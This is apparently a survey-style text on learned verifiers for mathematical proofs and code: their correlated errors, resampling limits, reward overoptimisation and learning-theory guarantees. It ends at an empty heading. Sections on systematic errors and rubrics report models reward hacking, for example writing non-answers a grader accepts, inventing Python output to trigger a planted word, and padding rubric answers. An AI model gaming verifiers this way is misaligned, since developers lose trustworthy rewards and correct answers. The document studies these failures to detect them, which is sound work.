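The clearest measurement is an appendix to a paper about training data. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, had GPT-5.6 Luna review each answer to a university mathematics problem eight times, with a reference solution, and accepted the answer only if no review found an error. Experts then checked 600 answers. They weighted the results to represent the whole collection:

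| Reviews that found no error | Share of all answers | Answers in which experts found a substantive error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 96.4% |

From these figures, about 61% of the wrong answers drew an objection from all eight reviews, and about 6% drew none. If every review had the same independent chance of missing an error, the 61% figure would imply a 6% chance of a miss per review, and all eight would miss the same error less than once in a billion. Since all eight missed about 6% of the errors, some errors must be much harder for this model to detect than others.

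Fang and colleagues report a "false acceptance rate" of 8.7%, but this is the share of answers accepted by the verifier that experts didn't accept. The verifier accepted about 7% of wrong answers, and its false rejection rate is about 22%. Small models wrote the answers, so the verifier would probably miss more errors in a stronger model's proofs.

Naik and colleagues found two ways that verifiers come to accept bad proofs, both present in every model they studied. The verifier either repeats the flawed reasoning and agrees with it, or supplies a missing argument without reporting the gap. Both would produce errors shared by the writer and the verifier, because a verifier with training similar to the writer's accepts the same plausible mistakes, and a capable one fills familiar gaps without detecting them.

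Changing the model doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of grader with different designs also made errors in the same places, and that paying for a vendor's better model didn't change this.

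Making checks longer or more varied helps more than repeating the same check. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by a small open model and saw almost no improvement. Letting the same model think for longer in a single check raised its score on steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Naik and colleagues searched for 12 differently worded prompts, such as an instruction to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial. Using all 12 caught 137 of the 140 errors, while using the best one alone caught 108.

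Those prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of valid proofs, so the researchers designed a second set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Like a threshold, the voting rule trades off accepting invalid proofs against rejecting valid ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring unanimity makes acceptances more trustworthy, while a majority vote accepts more valid proofs.

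### How each kind of verifier fails

A kernel bug, like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, has to be fixed only once. Anyone who relied on the faulty version can then recheck their old proofs with the fixed one, which will reject any that depended on the bug.

A person can read a formal statement to check that it is the intended one, but people increasingly use language models for this. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) accepts a Lean statement as faithful only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both give it at least 9 out of 10. In one audit, this rule agreed with human judgement on 54 of 59 statements. The paper warns that the two models' errors are correlated, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. When a user relies on such a check, the kernel guarantees that the proof is valid, but a learned verifier judges whether it proves the intended statement.

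Learned verifiers make mistakes even on ordinary inputs. GPT-5.6 Luna can approve a flawed textbook proof eight times, with nothing in those approvals to distinguish it from a correct proof. Disagreement between reviews is a useful warning, since answers with a single objection were wrong four times as often as answers with none, but it can't reveal errors that every review misses.

Finding a false acceptance doesn't lead to a repair like Lean's. The user learns that this proof was wrong, but not which other verdicts share the cause. A stricter prompt or more training may fix this case but break others. The strict marking prompt, for example, nearly eliminated false acceptances but rejected many valid proofs. Someone has to measure both error rates again after any such change.

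### Human referees make mistakes too

People who check proofs also miss errors, and on some tasks the best learned verifiers are now nearly as reliable. In the textbook study, two experts working separately agreed with each other on 89.4% of answers, while GPT-5.6 Luna's combined verdict agreed with the experts' final verdict on 85.9%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experts' lead may be small or absent.

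Experts disagree more about details. When two of them rejected the same textbook answer, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time. The olympiad experts in the planted-error study gave identical marks to 58% of solutions and marks within a point of each other to 85%. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed on an answer.

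*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working without Lean, gave exactly the right answer on 72.29% of 350 olympiad proofs. It had to identify the first wrong step or, if there was none, judge the proof correct. This result should lower expectations of any verifier that has to find an exact step, although part of the shortfall may come from doubt about where an error begins.

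Learned verifiers therefore compare much better with referees than with Lean. But the comparison with referees is incomplete, because these studies report how often experts agree, not how often two experts make the same mistake, which is what matters to a journal that sends a paper to two referees. The experts also had reference solutions, which neither they nor the model would have for an open problem.

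Experts also show when they are unsure, which a bare verdict doesn't record. ProcessBench's annotators slowed down and hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers knew that the task needed more support. In the textbook study, annotators recorded their confidence, and a third expert reviewed every low-confidence case.

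## What happens when a model is selected or trained against a verifier that errs?

A verifier's mistakes matter more when its verdicts decide which answers a model returns or learns to write. If a program samples answers until the verifier accepts one, false acceptances limit how often the returned answer is right, however many samples the program can draw. Training can be worse, because a model can learn to write the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Random mistakes do much less harm in training and mostly slow it down.

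### The resampling ceiling

Suppose a program draws answers to one problem until the verifier accepts one. Because the draws are independent, an answer accepted on the fiftieth draw is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. The formula for trust in an acceptance gives this probability, which doesn't depend on the number of draws.

Extra draws only make it likelier that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of ending up with a correct answer after at most *N* draws:

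$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pt + (1-p)f$$

As before, *t* and *f* are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers. The model answers this problem correctly with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts any one draw with probability *s*. As *N* grows, the bracket approaches 1 and *S* approaches *pt*/*s*, the probability that an accepted answer is correct.

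With the values from the earlier worked example (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.01), the ceiling is about 15%. One draw succeeds 0.9% of the time and ten draws 7%. A hundred draws practically reach the ceiling, so further draws barely help. Yet a hundred draws have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer, a probability researchers call coverage. The success rate is much lower than coverage because the verifier usually accepts a wrong answer first.

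If *f* is zero, as it is for Lean's kernel barring bugs, the ceiling is 100%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that coverage is useful only with a sound verifier. Without one, a common fallback is a majority vote, whose ceiling depends instead on whether the model's most frequent answer to each problem is right. In Iyengar's plots for Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, coverage reaches 98% with thousands of samples, while the majority vote stays near 43%.

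### Why hard problems suffer most

If answers to a single problem are drawn until the verifier accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is correct doesn't depend on the number of draws, but over a mixed set of problems, that chance falls as the number of draws rises. The verifier soon accepts an answer to each easy problem, so most of the problems that still need a tenth draw are hard ones, for which most answers are wrong.

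Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, model this with figures taken from Llama 3.1 8B on the HumanEval programming exercises. Of the tasks, 58% are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values imply the following:

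| Attempt | Share of unanswered tasks that are hard | Chance that a program accepted on this attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | over 99% | 38% |

After one attempt, the model returns a correct program for 56% of tasks, a wrong one for 11%, and nothing for 33%. With unlimited attempts, it returns a correct program for 72% and a wrong one for 28%. The extra attempts produce answers for the remaining third of tasks, but slightly more than half of those answers are wrong.

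Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy in this analysis is to stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If it does ten times as much harm, the best policy is not to use the model at all.

### What the experiments found

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to determine which programs were really correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

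Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models can't catch up with GPT-4o however many times they resample. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models whose curves were examined. The wrong programs that passed were concentrated in exercises with poor tests, so better tests would raise the highest achievable accuracy more than extra attempts would.

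Iyengar's later measurements are consistent with this, although they seem to contradict it. On HumanEval, the false acceptance rate rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its accepted programs are correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. The strong model's mistakes are subtler, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are more reliable.

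With a learned verifier, part of this effect comes from keeping the acceptance threshold fixed. Iyengar used 19 learned verifiers to score wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 verifiers accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, about what chance would produce. Anyone who switches to a stronger model should therefore reset the threshold, which isn't possible with unit tests because they have none.

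More checking can raise the ceiling, but only if it increases *t*/*f*. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased acceptance of correct ones. With 64 samples per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the extra calls brought essentially no gain. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to be accepted.

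A strict verifier can also hurt when there are few samples. One software agent fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt. When a learned verifier screened that attempt at a threshold of 0.5, the rate dropped to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to use instead. The best choice was no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

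### Overoptimisation

Best-of-*N* selection samples *N* answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest, rather than accepting any answer above a threshold. Its accuracy can fall as *N* grows. Suppose a verifier gives its highest scores to a rare kind of wrong answer. Ten samples will seldom include such an answer, but ten thousand probably will, and best-of-*N* will then select it.

Selecting or training a model against a verifier that errs can lead to overoptimisation, where the verifier's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this effect. They studied reward models, which are learned verifiers that score an answer by how much people would like it. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward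 model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used a small model's scores to select answers, or to train the model that wrote them, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

True quality rose at first and later declined. To describe the curve, they measured how far selection had moved the distribution of answers from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-N selection, this depends only on *N*:

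$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

*R* is the gain in true quality, α reflects how fast quality improves at the start, and β reflects how strongly further selection counteracts that improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, selecting the best of 8 samples gives a gain of 0.80. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 148 samples and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this equation using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

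For reinforcement learning, the best fit was *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger answer-writing models gained less from optimisation but overoptimised about as much as smaller ones.

Simple random noise can't explain the decline in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, an answer that scores one point higher is on average half a point better, so selecting for higher scores still improves quality on average. For quality to fall, the errors must have a different distribution or depend on the answer's content.

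A model stood in for people, and it judged preferences rather than correctness, so the fitted constants are weak evidence about today's proof verifiers. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

### Rules and models as graders in mathematics

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the verifier often only has to compare the final answer with a reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to do this and found different faults in each.

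More than 99% of the answers that hand-written rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because no set of rules covers every way to write an answer. For example, the rules may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". They did worse on harder datasets and on answers from stronger models, and they rejected more than 40% of the correct answers to general science questions.

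Language models recognised many answers that the rules had missed, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a small language model rechecks any answer the rules reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with each verifier. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

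The researchers then trained the small language model to be a better grader. On a fixed set of answers, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of its acceptances were right. But it was worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o, used as a more reliable judge, found that the answers were getting worse. Training eventually collapsed, and even the best version of the answering model from before the collapse scored only 55.6, barely above the result with rules. The answering model had learned to write non-answers that the grader marked as correct. Some of the other graders the researchers tested could also be made to accept answers with no content.

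A grader that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning stayed reliable throughout a similar training run. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the answer more opportunity to mislead the grader. However, writing out a check also makes generative verifiers more accurate. One training run with one such grader doesn't establish that omitting the reasoning made the difference, and comparing two final answers takes much less reasoning than checking a proof.

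### A cheap grader can be enough

The most encouraging evidence comes from a September 2026 study of rubric graders by Plesner and colleagues. They screened 52 language models as graders and selected 12 for training experiments on medical, legal and financial tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the medical tasks, and only the 8-billion-parameter model on the legal and financial tasks. They measured how well each grader agreed with three expensive reference models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), which also marked the trained models' answers.

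Agreement with the references did not reliably identify the best grader for training. On the full set of medical tasks, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok. Training with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, gave a score of 0.45. Across all the tasks, Gemma's results averaged 1.0 point out of 100 below those of the best grader in each setting. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

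Grader quality still mattered at the low end. The weakest grader, LFM2 24B, left the smallest Qwen3 model well below its starting point. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy lost 2.7 points on average, and 6.2 on the full medical set. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also ended up below its starting point when it graded its own answers. Its agreement with the references on the hard medical tasks did not predict this decline, since it was about the same as Gemma's (both had F1 scores of around 0.76).

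These results have several limitations. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the training results, so a team choosing a grader in advance should expect to do somewhat worse. They did not repeat runs under controlled conditions to measure the effect of chance, or test specifically whether models could learn to exploit the graders. The final judges were also models, so if they share a bias with the grader used in training, a model that learned to satisfy that bias would appear to have improved.

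### Errors that average out

Whether a verifier's errors ruin training depends largely on whether the model can influence them. Random errors occur at one fixed rate for correct answers and another for wrong answers, regardless of the answer's other features, so a model can't learn to cause them.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, takes a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Let the reward be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and let *p* be the share of correct answers in the group. On average, a correct answer earns *t*, a wrong one earns *f*, and the group earns *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Subtracting the average leaves

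$$(1-p)(t-f) \ \text{ for a correct answer}, \qquad -p(t-f) \ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers at rate *t* and incorrect ones at rate *f*, so that *t* − *f* is 1 for a perfect verifier. Random errors shrink the average training signal by a factor of *t* − *f*. If this difference is positive, training still pushes towards correct answers, but more weakly. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the factor but not the direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this into a theory of training in which noise mainly affects the speed of learning while *t* − *f* is positive. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero training makes wrong answers more likely.

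Training and selection call for different qualities in a verifier. Selection depends on the ratio *t*/*f*, which was 30 for AceMath-7B-RM and 2.5 for the language model that judged competition mathematics. If errors are random, training depends mainly on the difference *t* − *f*, which is 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM and 0.50 for the language model. The two would then be almost equally useful for training, although AceMath-7B-RM is far better at picking out a correct answer. However, Gupta and Joshi report that false acceptances hurt training somewhat more than false rejections at the same *t* − *f*.

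Experiments with artificial noise mostly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an earlier paper from Plesner's group, trained a model on programming tasks with random errors of both kinds. Its best score on unit tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%. At 50%, the verdicts are random, so the last score can't reflect anything learned from them. It more likely reflects the model's initial ability and the practice of reporting the best score from each run.

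Noise can do more harm than this. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although *t* − *f* was still 0.4. Even when noise only slows learning, a model trained on a fixed budget can end up permanently worse. The evidence is also harder to interpret because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. If so, some of the apparent tolerance for noise is specific to Qwen.

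### Errors that a model can learn

Systematic errors depend on something in the question or the answer, such as its format, its length or a particular phrase. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added such errors to a perfect verifier of decimal arithmetic to see the exact effect of each. Training with the error-free verifier raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

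In one version, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and then do the arithmetic more or less properly. Soon nearly every answer earned the full reward. Learning stops when all the answers in a group get the same reward, because none is above average. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

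When the magic word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote Python code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output, rather than adding the word to a good solution. At the start of training, a real attempt at the arithmetic earned a reward about one time in five, while code with made-up output earned it every time, so the model learned to write the code instead of doing the arithmetic.

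Egashira and colleagues looked at how often a planted phrase appeared before training, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average, to predict which outcome it would produce. Common phrases that tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse. Phrases that tended to appear in better answers led to a plateau, even if they were initially rare, because training on correct answers made them more common. Rare phrases that tended to appear in worse answers disappeared and did no harm.

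The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained model would be. In another version, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side, and training plateaued. The researchers then removed half of these errors, so that the verifier accepted near misses on one side only. The new verifier was strictly more accurate but produced a worse model, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

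Systematic false rejections were less damaging. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. The other learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Neither model could get any reward until it avoided the false rejections, and after that the verifier rewarded only correct answers.

Real verifiers also make systematic errors that models don't learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which weak unit tests inflated rewards by 8 points, but the errors didn't become more frequent and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. They also explain an apparent conflict between studies that found an imperfect verifier good enough and one that found noisy data destructive. The studies with good results flipped rewards at random. The other used answer keys that contained the model's own typical mistakes,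 which training then reinforced. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Exploiting a rubric

A model scored with a rubric can exploit a grader that marks unmet criteria as met, or a rubric that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two. With a weak medical grader, the share of wrong verdicts among the criteria that the model gained credit for rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong grader.

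The strong grader didn't solve the problem. Three leading models compared answers from before and after training with it. They chose the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the old answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers met more of the listed criteria but were worse in ways the rubric didn't cover, such as precision, relevance and brevity.

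*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern using one judge and two sets of criteria. With training, a medical model's answers scored higher on how much ground they covered but lower on physicians' criteria that training hadn't used. The answers also became four times as long. The reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Most rubrics award points for including things, so when those points are added up, a longer answer has more chances to gain points and little risk of losing them.

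This affects how to read the cheap-grader study. Its expensive judges scored the trained models with the same kind of rubrics used in training, so they would have missed any decline in qualities the rubrics left out. Gemma's one-point shortfall shows that it was nearly as good as the other graders at raising rubric scores. Doctors didn't compare the answers, so the study doesn't show whether patients would have received better ones.

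### Noticing the problem during training

Exploitation can't be detected from the reward alone, because the reward rises whether the model is improving or exploiting the verifier. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical check in which a stronger judge from another model family scores the same answers as the training grader every 20 training steps. If the training grader is only more lenient, its scores will be higher by a constant amount. A widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit that particular grader. The check can't detect errors that both judges make, and a stronger judge using the same rubric will also miss whatever the rubric omits.

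Developers have theoretical reasons to want outside information. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a developer observes while training against a verifier that errs is not enough, in general, to detect the wrong answers the verifier accepts, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct answers. For example, suppose the verifier accepts two styles of answer, one correct and the other wrong. If the correct style were wrong and the wrong one correct, every reward would be the same, so the developer couldn't tell from the rewards which style to discourage.

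To fix this, they audit some of the answers to see whether they are actually correct, and use the results to correct the training. At a given point in training, the correction makes wrong answers that the verifier accepts less likely and correct answers more likely, if it outweighs the verifier's push towards those wrong answers. In their experiments, auditing only part of the answers was enough for both.

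How much auditing a model needs depends on the kind of error the verifier makes. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. For errors that caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy. For the error that caused a collapse, they needed it on every other step. In most cases the model kept using the phrase that fooled the faulty verifier, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

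## What guarantee can a verifier learned from examples carry?

Learning theory can guarantee that a verifier trained on examples rarely errs, or even that it accepts no faulty argument on most problems. Both guarantees rest on assumptions that neural networks judging prose don't meet. The usable guarantees for a real verifier come from testing it on labelled solutions after training, and strong guarantees require large test sets. Showing with 95% confidence that a verifier accepts fewer than one in 10,000 wrong solutions requires testing it on about 30,000 wrong solutions.

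### Problems, traces and candidate verifiers

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) works out how many examples a verifier needs. In its framework, a reasoner answers a problem with a trace, a sequence of steps such as "subtract 6 from both sides". A verifier reads the problem and the steps so far, and accepts the latest step if it is legitimate given the earlier ones. To check a whole trace, it checks each step in order and rejects the trace at the first step that fails.

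Training starts from a class H of candidate verifiers. For example, given 20 rules of algebra, some valid and some not, H could contain one candidate for each possible set of valid rules. H would then have 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million. The theory assumes that one candidate in H is always right, and training has to find that candidate or one nearly as good.

### A low error rate on similar traces

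The learner receives *m* traces drawn independently from some distribution, each labelled with its first faulty step or as correct. It picks any candidate that judges all *m* traces correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate errs on at most a share ε of new traces from the same distribution, provided that

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For the proof, we call a candidate bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of traces. A bad candidate judges one random trace correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it judges all *m* correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them judges all *m* correctly is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

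For a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, ln|H| is about 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so *m* is about 1,700 traces. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 traces, while halving the error rate doubles the total. For infinite classes, a similar bound replaces ln|H| with the product of the VC dimension, which measures the class's flexibility, and the logarithm of the longest trace's length.

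### What retries do to the guarantee

Suppose half the traces in the training distribution are faulty, and the verifier errs on 1% of all traces, always by accepting a faulty one. It then accepts 2% of faulty traces. If a reasoner makes 100 independent attempts at a problem it can't solve, the verifier has an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

When a verifier rejects the third step of a trace, the reasoner rewrites that step and resubmits. The new trace no longer comes from the distribution that produced the training data, so the 1% bound doesn't apply to it. A fault that was rare in training may be common among revisions. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's own feedback can cause this shift in distribution, much as selecting by a fallible score causes overoptimisation.

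### Rejecting every faulty trace

A more ambitious goal is a verifier that, on most problems, rejects every faulty trace, no matter how different the trace is from the training data. On those problems, a reasoner cannot get a faulty trace accepted by trying repeatedly.

To reach this goal, Balcan and colleagues assume a finite set of possible steps and a gold-standard reasoner, a source that supplies every correct trace for each training problem. For example, the equation 2x + 6 = 10 might have two correct traces in a set of ten possible steps. One is to subtract 6 and then halve both sides, and the other is to halve both sides and then subtract 3. The two traces form a tree that branches at the start. At each of the three points where a step is due (the start, after subtracting 6, and after halving), the learner labels the steps that come next in the tree correct and the rest of the ten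 faulty. This problem therefore yields four correct and 26 faulty examples.

Those 26 examples cover every faulty trace, because a faulty trace must leave the tree at some step, and a verifier that rejects that step also rejects every continuation. The number of labels saved grows quickly with proof length. With 1,000 possible steps at each point and ten-step proofs, there are 10³⁰ possible traces, but a problem with one correct proof needs only 10,000 labels.

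The earlier argument also works when we count problems instead of traces. A candidate is bad if it makes any mistake on more than a fraction ε of problems, so each training problem reveals a mistake by a bad candidate with probability at least ε. About 1,700 problems are enough to learn a verifier that, on 99% of problems, accepts all the gold-standard traces and nothing else. The number of problems needed still grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, because each training problem comes with a complete list of correct traces, so any other trace is known to be wrong.

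This is a strong requirement for a verifier. If every problem has a single correct trace, anyone can use the verifier to write that trace by trying possible steps until it accepts one, then doing the same for the next step. When the set of possible steps is small, learning to verify in this sense is equivalent to learning to solve.

### When a problem has many correct proofs

Very few problems in ordinary language have a short list of correct answers. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that differ in their wording. Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that sees one randomly chosen correct trace per problem. A trace missing from the data may be faulty, or it may not have been chosen.

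Their algorithm for this case discards every candidate that rejects a training trace, then accepts a new trace only if all the remaining candidates accept it. It never discards the always-right candidate, so every faulty trace meets at least one no. The resulting verifier is sound on every problem, but it rejects a correct trace whenever any surviving candidate is too strict. To accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct traces on all but a share ε of problems, it is enough to have

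$$m = \frac{|H|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

examples. (The original proof of this bound had a flaw, which Feras Saad noticed and the researchers then fixed.) For a million candidates, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the costs compare as follows:

| What the learner sees | What the verifier achieves | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| Traces labelled with their first faulty step | Errs on at most 1% of similar traces | 1,700 traces |
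| Every correct trace for each problem | Makes no mistake on 99% of similar problems | 1,700 problems |
| One random correct trace per problem | Accepts no faulty trace, and accepts 90% of correct ones on 99% of problems | 693 million problems |

For some classes of candidate verifiers, any algorithm needs a number of examples that grows linearly with the size of the class. Suppose a problem has 1,000 equally common styles of proof, exactly one of which is faulty, and each of 1,000 candidates rejects a different style. A correct proof eliminates only the candidate that rejects its style. After 250 examples, at least 750 styles could still be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts half of the correct proofs must accept at least 250 of those styles, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting the faulty one.

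Some classes of verifiers can be learned from fewer examples. With the 20 rules of algebra, the algorithm in effect trusts only rules that have appeared in a correct trace, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules rather than with the million candidate verifiers. This works because, for any two candidates in the class, the verifier that accepts only what both accept is also in the class.

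Learning to produce correct answers can also take far fewer examples than learning to check them. Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner shown one correct answer per question can learn to answer correctly from a number of examples logarithmic in the size of the class. This is possible because the learner has to find only one safe answer to each question, while a verifier has to judge every answer.

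A practical rule similar to the unanimous rule rejects a proof if any of several checks finds a fault. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had GPT-5-mini check each proof as a whole, then in halves, then in quarters. On IMO-GradingBench, this cut the model's false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18% and raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%. The theory's guarantee of zero false acceptances doesn't apply here because none of the seven checks is always right.

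### Learning from a reasoner that reacts

*Verify to Amplify*, a follow-up by Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Traces arrive one at a time and may depend on all of the verifier's earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step. The theory counts the verifier's mistakes over a sequence of any length.

If both kinds of mistake are tolerable, the verifier can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a million candidates allow at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a faulty step may have to make as many as 999,999 false rejections, since each might eliminate only one candidate. Tolerating one false acceptance reduces the worst case to 1,413 mistakes. In the example with 1,000 styles of proof, it reduces the worst case to one mistake, because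 the verifier can accept everything until the faulty style turns up and reject that style from then on.

Such a verifier can make a weak reasoner reliable. A reasoner that gets each step right half the time gets a ten-step proof right about once in 1,000 attempts. If the verifier screens every step and the reasoner retries the rejected ones, it will usually complete the proof. When a step takes too many attempts, the system answers "I don't know". The bound on its chance of giving a wrong proof depends only on the verifier's false acceptances.

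The researchers also show that the method of collecting training data matters. A verifier can learn from records of a reasoner working with an expert who never rejects a valid step. These records omit what the reasoner does after a wrongful rejection, when it may make errors that appear nowhere in the data. For some classes, a verifier trained this way either rejects a large share of valid work or accepts far more faulty steps than one trained on the reasoner's reactions to the verifier's own verdicts. But training on those reactions requires an expert to be available throughout, or a complete list of correct traces instead.

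### Do prose and neural networks fit the theory?

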